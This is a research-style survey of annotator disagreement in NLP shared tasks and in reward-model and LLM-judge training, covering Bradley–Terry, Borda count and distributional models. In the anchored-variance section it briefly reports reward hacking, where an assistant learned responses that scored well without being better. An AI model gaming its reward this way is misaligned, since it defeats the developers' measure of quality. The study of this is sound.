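| No demographics | 0.295 | 0.156 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| No training on the competition data | 0.316 | 0.191 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
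| No extra training of either kind | 0.336 | 0.192 | 0.129 | 0.243 |

Past labels made a significant difference on all four datasets. Demographics made a small difference on irony and none on the other three, which agrees with what Orlikowski and colleagues found. On paraphrase, the model had trained on 400 ratings from each annotator, and the prompt also included the annotator's ID. Its error still nearly doubled when the prompt showed only one past label, so the model used labels in the prompt much better than those it had seen in training.

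However, prompting with past labels was not enough for irony. Without training on the competition data, Opt-ICL only equalled the baseline, and the larger, 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 0.312 without extra training. DeMeVa's method worked with GPT-4o, but with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B its error on irony was between 0.375 and 0.399, worse than the baseline's. Ignatev and colleagues attribute this to weak support for some of the nine languages. Current models are much stronger than any of these, so the gap between prompting and training may have narrowed.

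The fourth-placed team, Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025), came to a different conclusion about demographics. In *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, they added annotators' characteristics to small BERT-family models. Combining characteristics improved predictions on all four datasets, although a single one sometimes worked best. Nationality and ethnicity helped most. On the irony dataset, the only one that records ethnicity, the system's error in predicting individual annotators' labels was still 0.311, statistically tied with the baseline.

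These findings are compatible if demographics mainly help a model recognise people from its training data, as they did for Orlikowski and colleagues. Opt-ICL could learn how someone labels from the examples in its prompt, so a description of the person added little. The McMaster models had no such examples, but every annotator in the test data was also in the training data. With only four annotators, as in the paraphrase and inference data, age alone may identify someone. The McMaster result is therefore weak evidence that nationality or ethnicity predicts the labels of people outside the training data.

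### Explanations that gave away the answer

On paraphrase and inference, twinhter predicted individual annotators' judgments with far less error than any other system, which Leonardelli and colleagues attribute to the annotators' explanations. Nguyen and Dang's system took as input the two texts, followed by the explanation that the annotator had written for that item. They describe no different input for the test items, so the system apparently received these explanations in testing too.

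Receiving the annotator's explanation makes the task much easier. One annotator gave −1 to a pair of questions about starting work at different firms and wrote, "The companies are different." A model that receives this comment has the reason for the low rating and only needs to convert it into a number. Opt-ICL used explanations only in the examples of past labels and had to predict the new rating without one, so the two systems solved different problems.

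Inferring a person's label from their reasons could help check annotations. But a new text has no labels or explanations yet, so twinhter's first-place results don't show how well anyone could predict reactions to it.

### What the competitions leave unproven

Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the 2025 edition did not test predictions for unfamiliar annotators. To predict how its users would react to a post, a platform would first need labels from those users, or evidence that a sample of them could represent the rest. Ten past labels per person were enough for DeMeVa, so collecting them is feasible for a panel but not for millions of users.

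The soft-label track was also easier than the task a platform would face. Systems could see which people had labelled each test item, and Opt-ICL averaged its predictions over exactly those people, so it was predicting the votes of a known panel of about five. To estimate the opinion of a population, a developer would have to choose whose predictions to average, a choice *Jury Learning* leaves to its user. Predicting for more people would also take longer. Opt-ICL took 23.5 hours on one graphics processor to make 18,693 irony predictions, or about 4.5 seconds each, so predicting a hundred people's reactions to one post would take seven and a half minutes. Sorensen and Choi had not optimised for speed, and standard techniques could reduce this time considerably.

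On paraphrase and inference, a system can do well by learning the habits of four annotators, so the results are little evidence about people in general. The 50 test items are also too few to separate good systems from each other. Opt-ICL, DeMeVa and twinhter tied for first on the paraphrase soft labels, with distances from 0.983 to 1.200.

The competitions also did not test whether better predictions lead to better decisions. A moderation team might make fairer choices if it had a forecast of who will object to a post, or it might follow the predicted majority. The average errors may also hide worse predictions for annotators who disagree with the majority, as Lowmanstone and colleagues found elsewhere.

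### EXIST and the 2026 season

The idea has spread furthest through EXIST, a yearly competition on detecting sexism in social media in English and Spanish. It began in 2021 and adopted the LeWiDi approach in 2023, first for tweets, then for memes and TikTok videos. *Overview of EXIST 2025* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2025) reports that 114 teams submitted predictions that year, far more than in any LeWiDi edition.

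EXIST accepts both hard and soft predictions and scores each kind against labels of the same kind. When no label has enough votes, the organisers drop the item from the hard evaluation, so the hard scores exclude the items annotators disagree on most. Eight students labelled the videos in pairs of one man and one woman, and each pair labelled its own set of about 1,000. Each video therefore has only two labels, and its soft label, the share of annotators who found it sexist, can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

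The 2026 edition of EXIST added recordings of eye movements, heart rate and brain activity from people viewing the memes and videos, to try to capture reactions that their labels miss. In total, 122 teams submitted 1,306 sets of predictions. Although the competition was built around disagreement, most of these sets (783) used hard labels, which give a single answer, while 523 used soft labels.

LeWiDi seems to have had no edition in 2026. The NLPerspectives workshop, which hosted the 2025 competition, met in May 2026 without a shared task on its programme. LeWiDi has so far run every two years, so the next edition would be due in 2027.

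## How reward models treat divided preferences

Most reward models learn from pairs of chatbot responses, which the LeWiDi competitions never included. A reward model gives each response one score, so only the gap between two scores can reflect how the annotators split.

### The gap that a three-to-two vote calls for

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B, and three prefer A. Let $d$ be A's score minus B's. If the developer trains on all five labels, the total penalty is the same as for the earlier tweet that split three to two, with the probability now set by the score gap:

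$$L(d) = -3\ln\sigma(d) - 2\ln(1-\sigma(d))$$

As before, the penalty is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that requires a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41.

If the developer merges the votes first, the penalty is $-\ln\sigma(d)$. Widening the gap $d$ always lowers this penalty, as it would after a unanimous vote.

| Score gap | Predicted share preferring A | Average penalty, all five labels | Penalty, majority label |
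|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.927 | 0.127 |
| 5 | 99% | 2.007 | 0.007 |

In practice the gap stays finite, because training stops and the same parameters have to score every other response. But the two methods should still produce visibly different models. Majority labels don't distinguish a three-to-two pair from a five-to-nothing pair, whereas training on all the labels should give contested pairs small gaps and unanimous pairs large ones. A developer could then find the divided pairs by looking for small gaps.

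### What people disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked whether this happens. They obtained the individual labels behind two preference datasets whose makers had published only merged ones. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked a slight preference, a significant preference or a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger one as significant.

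A pair counted as divided if annotators favoured different responses and at least one preference was significant. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in both directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The original release of HelpSteer2 excluded samples with high disagreement, so developers who downloaded it could not see them.

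The larger percentages need care because a single dissenter makes a pair count as divided. Suppose one response is always plainly better and each of four annotators independently picks the wrong one 10% of the time. About 34% of the pairs would still count as divided. Mistakes are a less likely explanation when annotators on both sides had significant preferences.

To find the causes, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. A pair can belong to several, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

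| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

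One user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response was 356 words long and the other 53, and sensible people could prefer either. Another prompt, "Pretend you are a postgresql server," could be read in two ways. One response described the virtues of PostgreSQL, a database program, in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

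Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. The errors in the last row are mistakes in the responses. Some annotators may have missed them, which would count as annotation error, while others may have noticed them but thought them unimportant.

The categories are also a matter of judgement. When three of the researchers classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, their alpha was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Annotators could have disagreed about a difference in length, but that difference does not show that each would give the same answer again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who repeated their comparisons three days later changed about a third of their choices.

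### Large gaps on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, some on merged labels and others on every annotator's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Some models used the Bradley–Terry formula, while others, for HelpSteer2 only, predicted the 1-to-5 scores directly. When trained on merged labels, the score-predicting models gave an average gap between the two responses of 1.57 points on pairs with an agreed winner and 0.86 on pairs that most annotators called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on divided pairs, and 1.34 on those where annotators on both sides had significant preferences. The researchers describe the gaps on divided and agreed pairs as similar, though the gap was about a fifth smaller on divided pairs. The gap was also larger where the division was deeper, whereas a developer would want it to be smaller there.

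Training on all the labels made the models less confident whether or not annotators disagreed. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, the Bradley–Terry model's average probability for the response it favoured fell from 79% to 67%, a level better suited to a two-to-one vote. On ties, it fell from 66% to 58%. Label smoothing had a similar effect in the experiments on images and inference, where it made predictions less certain without showing which items divide people.

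The researchers then tested directly whether small gaps identify divided pairs. They used AUROC, the probability that the model's measure rates a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen undivided one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and training on all the labels made no consistent difference.

This is surprising given the mathematics of the three-to-two vote, because a model that had learned the right gap for every pair would do far better than chance. But that calculation applies to a pair whose votes the developer already has. On a new pair, the model has to predict disagreement from the text alone, and four votes per training pair give only a noisy measure of disagreement to learn from. Ni and colleagues' small trained models also had almost no success at this on HelpSteer2.

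A small reward gap is also ambiguous, since annotators may be split or may mostly have no preference. If the undivided pairs in the test included ties, as the low AUROC values suggest, a model could correctly give small gaps to both divided and tied pairs and still fail to tell them apart.

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a related weakness in a much smaller test. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs, so the reference was their guesses about the public rather than counted votes. A widely used reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer, but at 0.57 for prompts with several.

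As a partial remedy, Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model judge each training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to leave a wider gap between the two responses' scores when the judgments were more one-sided. The correlation for prompts with several correct answers rose to 0.63, and the other figure hardly changed. When the judgments divide evenly, the method adds nothing to the target gap, but each pair keeps its original single label, and training on that label still pushes the gap up without limit.

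### What pooled training optimises

A single score per response can't always represent the votes, even with unlimited data. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a Bradley–Terry model learns when its input omits something that affects people's choices, such as the annotator's identity. They call this missing information hidden context.

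They proved that if the data cover all pairs of responses equally, the trained scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the $n - 1$ others:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Suppose there are three responses to a prompt. Three annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A.

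| Response | Share preferring it to A | Share preferring it to B | Share preferring it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Three of the five annotators prefer A to B, yet B has the higher Borda count. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B about 0.31 above A, which implies that 42% of people prefer A to B. Fitted to the comparisons between A and B alone, the scores would put A 0.41 above B. Adding C to the data reverses the order, although no annotator's preference between A and B changes.

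B is a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last and two people rank it first. But the developer never chose this voting rule, and the result depends on which other responses happened to be in the data. Although most preference datasets compare only two responses per prompt, a reward model scores similar responses similarly, so comparisons for one prompt can still shift the scores for another.

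Borda count also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that including the information takes one point of benefit from each of 80% of users and gives ten points to each of the other 20%. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so the assistant should include it if the aim is to maximize average benefit. But because 80% of users prefer a response without it, the trained reward model scores the response that includes it 1.39 lower.

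A better training method cannot solve this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone do not contain enough information to recover the average benefit, because each vote records which response a person prefers but not how strongly. They found that pooled training still ranks responses by average benefit if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every response. They also warn against giving more weight to intense preferences, since the people with the most extreme ones may want something dangerous.

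### Reward models that predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model should predict a distribution of scores for each response, which makes it a distributional reward model. In their simplest version, people's scores for a response follow a bell curve, and the model predicts its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The probability that someone prefers A is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

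Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the training penalty is $-\ln P(A \succ B)$ for each annotator who preferred A. Many combinations of means and standard deviations can now produce a 60% preference for A. If both standard deviations are 1, the means differ by 0.36. If both are 4, they differ by 1.43. A second version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores instead of assuming a normal distribution.

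They tested both versions on a dataset in which half the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The bell-curve model attributed 89% of the variation in scores to the responses themselves when trained on the helpfulness half, 77% when trained on the harmlessness half and 53% when trained on the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that information was missing.

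The predicted spread also made the scores safer to use. An ordinary model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of prompts written to trick an assistant into giving one. With the second version, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced this to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. However, the hidden context was a difference in instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who disagree while answering the same question.

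The original bell-curve model did much less well on disagreement between people. Zhang and colleagues found that it detected divided pairs slightly better than chance, but predicted annotators' preferences so poorly that it was hardly usable. That version ignores ties and doesn't distinguish slight from significant preferences. Their own version accounts for both, treating a difference of less than 0.5 between an annotator's two scores as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

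Suppose A and B have the same mean score. The table shows the labels the model would predict when the difference between an annotator's two scores has a standard deviation of 1 or 3.

| Label | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 7% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 24% | 13% |
| Tie | 38% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 24% | 13% |
| B significantly better | 7% | 31% |

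An ordinary reward model would give the two responses in each pair equal scores. Here, the first column describes people who mostly have no strong preference, while the second describes two groups with opposing preferences. During training, the researchers compared such predictions with the full distribution of annotators' labels.

They also trained a model to predict what share of annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5, and flagged a response as divisive if it was likely to receive both 1s and 5s. This method needs separate scores for each response, which only HelpSteer2 has.

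| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority label | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Original bell-curve model | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Bell curve with strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Share of annotators giving each score | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

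The new models therefore detect some divided pairs with little or no loss of accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65 is modest. Suppose that 15% of pairs are deeply divided, and that the model's measure of division follows a bell curve of the same width for divided and undivided pairs. If a developer flagged the top tenth of pairs using the best of these models, about 30% of the flagged pairs would be divided, and 80% of all divided pairs would be missed. Flagging at this level of accuracy is useful for choosing which pairs to show to more annotators, but not for dropping pairs automatically.

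### Fixing the scale, and the shape

Another problem with bell-curve models is that who-won labels cannot show whether a standard deviation of 2 is large. If every mean and every standard deviation doubles, the fraction inside $\Phi$ stays the same, and so does every predicted preference. Adding a constant to every mean also leaves the predictions unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, solve this by adding two labels, called anchors, for individual responses. One records whether the response passes a low bar for quality, and the other records whether it passes a high bar.

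Put the bars at 0 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low bar and a 50% chance of passing the high one, only a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1 fits. If the chances are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 2. In general, with bars $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ and chances $q_1$ and $q_2$ of passing them:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1) - \Phi^{-1}(q_2)}$$

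Two bars give two equations for two unknowns, the mean and the spread, so each has only one solution. The thresholds that Zhang and colleagues set for ties and slight preferences also restrict the scale, but using them requires annotators to record how strongly they prefer a response.

Fang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary models on four datasets. With MultiPref and a small Llama model, anchors from a DeepSeek language model raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 71.7% to 80.4%. On PPE-P, a test of human preferences, the method scored 58.2%, slightly below the 59.3% of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the split votes. A bell-curve model without anchors did about as well as Bradley–Terry overall, which supports the claim that predicting a spread helps little unless something fixes its scale.

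The gains are harder to interpret because of where the anchors came from. Few datasets contain such labels, so the researchers took them from an existing reward model or from language models. The ordinary models had no access to these extra judgements, so some of the improvement may come from copying a stronger model's judgements of quality. Each response also gets both of its labels from a single source, and these labels contain no information about how people differ. The spread they help determine may partly reflect how hard that source's labels are to predict.

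The method did hold up better when the researchers used the scores to train a small assistant. With the majority-label model and the plain bell-curve model, the assistant soon produced responses that scored well without being better, which did not happen with the anchored models. However, the researchers measured quality with another reward model rather than a panel of people.

A bell curve also has only one peak. If half of all annotators give a response 1 and the other half give it 5, the fitted curve is highest at 3, a score that nobody gave. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, avoid this by adapting the technique behind many image generators. Their model starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a score. Repeating this many times for one response produces a distribution of scores that can have any number of peaks. They checked these distributions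 against repeated human ratings and found more peaks where people disagreed more.

That approach still depends on what the labels record. For data with only a winner and a loser, Wang and colleagues had to invent the target scores, placing every winner the same fixed distance above its loser. A narrow majority and a unanimous vote therefore produce the same targets.

### When people would accept both responses

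All these models take the annotators' choices as given, but forcing annotators to choose can create apparent disagreement, as Guerdan and colleagues pointed out. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice in *Hidden Consensus*. Twenty Malaysian participants read prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three responses written by different language models. They marked each response as acceptable or not, and could accept all three or none. Three participants judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts.

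On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Picking the most accepted response as the winner would discard the others, and on 44 prompts the top responses tied. On one prompt about a private company's language policy, the winner gave practical advice and the discarded response explained the tension between national identity and business custom.

The 79% figure can't show that the accepted responses represent distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure therefore follows almost entirely from participants' willingness to accept most of what they read. Their written reasons are better evidence of distinct viewpoints, though Chua and colleagues present only a few as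 illustrations.

Chua and colleagues found that in 70% of cases, a participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt. Some close votes between two responses may therefore not be real conflicts. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, but such a model could give both responses high scores. Training it on majority labels works against this by pushing the two scores apart.

### Language models as judges

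Developers increasingly use language models to judge which of two responses is better, both to evaluate assistants and to produce training labels. Zhang and colleagues gave one such judge the prompt from a popular public chatbot ranking and recorded how often it chose a winner instead of declaring a tie.

| Human votes on the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
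| Agreed tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Divided | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when annotators disagreed about a pair as when they agreed. Picking a winner is defensible when three of four annotators prefer the same response. It is harder to defend when some annotators significantly prefer one response and others significantly prefer the other, but the judge was no less decisive on these pairs in either dataset.

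When one response complied with a contentious request and the other refused, the judge chose the compliant one in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Zhang and colleagues then used their best distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that relies on such a judge. On 21 of them, people could reasonably disagree about whether to comply, and the judge preferred the compliant response every time. On six others, one assistant asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost five times. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an assistant can lose points for a policy that many people would prefer. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks.

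Developers usually defend a judge by showing that it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) shows that this comparison favours the judge, because the judge is compared with a label pooled from several people, which is more stable than any one person's answer. Suppose the judge and every annotator each give the right answer 80% of the time. Two annotators will agree on 68% of yes-or-no items, but the judge will agree with a majority of five on 77%, so it looks better than the annotators even though it is equally accurate. When the researchers compared people and judges on equal terms, people did better overall on all three benchmarks, and the judges' apparent advantage on contested items was no longer evidence of superhuman judgement.

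A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people the developer hired. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examined MultiPref pairs on which most crowdworkers favoured one answer and most experts favoured the other. One recent open-weight judge agreed with the crowdworkers on 46% of these pairs and with the experts on 34%. Two other judges also agreed with the crowdworkers more often, but by smaller margins. Changing the required output format had a larger effect. With the same prompt and settings, one judge gave the same verdict in both formats on only 47% of 500 items. It reversed its preference on 149 items, all but three in the same direction, so a developer who used it to label preference pairs would get substantially different training data from each format.

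## Whether a consistent assistant needs labels that agree

A dataset can record that five people split three to two over a pair of responses, but an assistant has to give the next user an answer. Some developers therefore want convergent labels, on which annotators agree because they already share a standard or have been trained to apply one. They argue that reward models learn badly from conflicting labels, that measuring a split costs too much, that majority votes can contradict each other, and that a company must be able to say in advance how its assistant will behave. Perspectivists have good replies to most of these arguments, but their reply to the demand for predictable behaviour is incomplete.

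### Conflicting labels and superficial cues

The most detailed evidence for cleaner labels comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, in which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe reward models they built at Skywork AI. When they mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences in early experiments, the models picked up superficial cues, such as text formatting. A plausible explanation is that opposite labels cancel out. If half the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the model learns no overall preference about length. If the preferred answers also happen to contain slightly more bullet points, the model can still reduce its training error by rewarding bullet points. Liu and colleagues give no figures for this effect and mention it only in an appendix, because they had not studied it enough.

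Their main experiments tested curation. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. For about a million of these, language models described the task, how objective and controversial it was, and what a good response needed, and wrote a guideline for judging that pair. For a smaller set, human annotators corrected the descriptions and picked the better response, using search engines to check facts and language models to run code. This is prescriptive annotation with a separate rule for every pair. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for pairs that their reward model got wrong and collected more like them. Finally, reward models and language models filtered the remaining pairs, which left 26 million curated pairs.

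The table shows average scores on standard reward model tests, from an earlier version of the data with 16 million pairs. "Reversed" means the researchers swapped the winner and loser in pairs that failed the filter and put them back into training.

| Training data | Start | After four rounds | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncurated pairs | 70.0 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
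| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, rejected pairs reversed | 73.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated pairs did not beat the model the researchers had started from. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the curated data outscored every earlier open reward model, including ones almost nine times its size, on all seven tests. It was also better for training assistants. A small Llama model trained with it averaged 40.9 on four tests of chat quality, compared with 34.4 when trained with an older, larger reward model.

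A perspectivist can accept all of this and reply that the filter removed both mistakes and disagreements, but probably more mistakes. Language models had labelled much of the public data. About three quarters of the pairs concerned objective matters, mainly factual questions and code. Annotators worked on objective, uncontroversial pairs first and discarded any pair they could not decide. When people checked a sample of the reversed pairs, they agreed with the new label 92% of the time. If those pairs had divided people 60/40, agreement would have been nearer 60%.

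Another experiment compared three ways of using human annotators, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, the score rose to 71.4. When they also saw the descriptions and guidelines, it rose to 72.1. The full protocol, which added search engines and language models, raised it to 74.2. The largest gain came when annotators could check facts and code. The guidelines added 0.7 points, hardly more than the 0.6-point difference between the three sets of data before the experiment began. The full protocol also contained more detailed instructions, so the comparison can't completely separate the effect of better-informed annotators from that of more uniform ones.

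The tests reward agreement, since a prediction counts as right only if it matches a single winner. Liu and colleagues suspect that this partly explains their results, because the test pairs they read had clear winners. One test, RewardBench 2, has a section called Ties, where questions have several right answers. The 8-billion-parameter model scored higher overall than the twelve leading rivals listed, but nine of them beat it on Ties. Most of those nine were much larger, so size may explain their higher scores there.

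Real disagreement seems to do less damage than bad labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's lowered accuracy only slightly. Opposite labels also stop contradicting each other once the model is given information that distinguishes them, such as who gave each label or which standard that person applied. Liu and colleagues noticed a similar effect when they wrote out beforehand what each pair was supposed to reward, which helped them prevent superficial cues by keeping conflicting preferences apart. They used the descriptions to avoid conflicts, but a perspectivist could use them to keep both sides in the data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences.

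### The price of measuring a split

Suppose a developer wants to be 95% confident about which of two responses most people prefer. If a share $p$ of the population prefers A, the number of labels needed is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

With this many labels, the margin of error equals the distance between $p$ and an even split. But about half of samples will show less than the true share, so the developer has only about an even chance of establishing the majority. The last column gives the number of labels needed for an 80% chance.

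| True split | Labels from the formula | Labels for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 75/25 | 12 | 29 |
| 60/40 | 92 | 194 |
| 55/45 | 380 | 783 |

Liu and colleagues estimate that each annotated pair cost them between $0.10 and $0.70, so collecting 92 labels for a single pair would cost between $9 and $64. Their team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, enough to settle about 20 to 30 such pairs, but it was too small to supply 92 different opinions. Convergent labels are far cheaper because they require fewer annotators. If annotators apply a written rule and each is independently right 90% of the time, a majority of three is right 97% of the time.

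Three labels are enough instead of ninety-two because the developer is using them to determine what the rule requires, not to estimate what people prefer. By writing the rule, the developer has already decided which side of a 60/40 split is correct, which may be sensible but doesn't show what people want.

A developer also doesn't have to establish the majority view on every pair. A reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, so it can learn about as much about one kind of pair from 92 people who each label a different example as from 92 labels on a single example. A varied panel can therefore supply one label per pair at the same price as a uniform one. However, such data doesn't show which pairs people disagree on or which labels are mistakes. Where several people have labelled each pair anyway, as in MultiPref, keeping their separate labels costs almost nothing.

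### Majorities that go in circles

Majority votes can contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. Suppose three people rank three responses to the same prompt:

| Annotator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three annotators compare responses A, B and C. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and 2 and 3 prefer C to A. To match these majorities, a reward model would need $r_A > r_B$, $r_B > r_C$ and $r_C > r_A$, which is impossible because the first two inequalities make A's score higher than C's. The Marquis de Condorcet described this voting paradox in the eighteenth century. A Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same score, so it predicts an even split on every pair, although the annotators split two to one on each. The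 problem would not arise if the annotators shared a ranking.

Liu and colleagues expect such cycles mainly among near ties, on subjective tasks with several good answers, and where groups of annotators have conflicting preferences. They treat reward scores as an approximation of data that contain some cycles, and use their filters to correct or discard contradictory labels. They do not report how many cycles they found, so their experiments do not show how much harm cycles do.

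Perspectivists can reply that the contradiction appears only when someone merges the labels. A model with a separate output for each annotator could represent all nine choices, but the assistant would still have to give one response. Equal scores are a fair summary of these votes, though, because each response is one person's favourite, another's second choice and the third person's last. The developer can therefore choose any of the three responses without treating the annotators worse overall.

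Cycles are also fairly uncommon in small panels. If three annotators ranked three responses at random, a cycle would appear in 1 case out of 18, and people who share some standards should usually produce fewer. Many preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so they can't contain a cycle within a prompt.

Agreement does not guarantee coherence either. Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to choose whichever response is better on at least two of three criteria: accuracy, brevity and tone. If the responses rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on brevity, and C, A, B on tone, everyone who applies the rule correctly will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The annotators would agree perfectly, but no set of scores for the three responses could match their choices. A developer who wants coherent scores needs annotators to follow a rule that produces a ranking, such as adding up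 each response's points.

### Treating like requests alike

The argument from accountability does not depend on how well reward models learn. A company whose assistant has hundreds of millions of users needs to tell them what to expect. If the assistant helps one person and refuses another who makes the same request in the same circumstances, the second person has a reasonable complaint.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) defends the Model Spec, its public description of how the company's models should behave, partly on these grounds. OpenAI argues that people need to understand why an AI treats them as it does before they can challenge unfair treatment, and that a public standard helps them distinguish a bug from intended behaviour. It also expects specific guidance to reduce variation in responses to similar prompts. Annotators who reward whatever they personally like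 would train the assistant towards a different standard from the published one.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attempt at OpenAI to keep personal taste out of one part of training. The researchers broke the company's policy on refusals into simple statements about a response, such as that it contains an apology or judges the user. A language model checked each statement, and the researchers combined the results into a score that they added to the reward model's score.

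Both OpenAI and Anthropic now leave much to their models' judgement. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company revised its spec in October 2026 so that models would exercise good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The new spec's five underlying values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It drops much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Length and format were among the most common causes of divided preferences in *Diverging Preferences*, so the written standard now covers less of what annotators disagree about. Anthropic moved in a similar direction in January 2026 with a new constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models. The constitution replaced a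 list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, and kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases.

An assistant can apply one rule to everybody and still answer people differently, for example by giving short answers to those who want them and long answers to others. In the previous version of the spec, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by authority. Nobody could override the safety rules at the top, but users could change most defaults, and even an indirect cue was enough to change those at the lowest level. For example, a user who asked the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate had set aside the default against swearing. Cases are harder when the user has expressed no preference or when other people have a stake in the answer.

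### Consistent answers from a 60/40 split

The main perspectivist reply is that an assistant can behave consistently even if its training labels disagree. Developers usually train an assistant to earn a high reward while penalising it for drifting away from the model they started with. The penalty discourages it from exploiting errors in the reward model. Training maximises:

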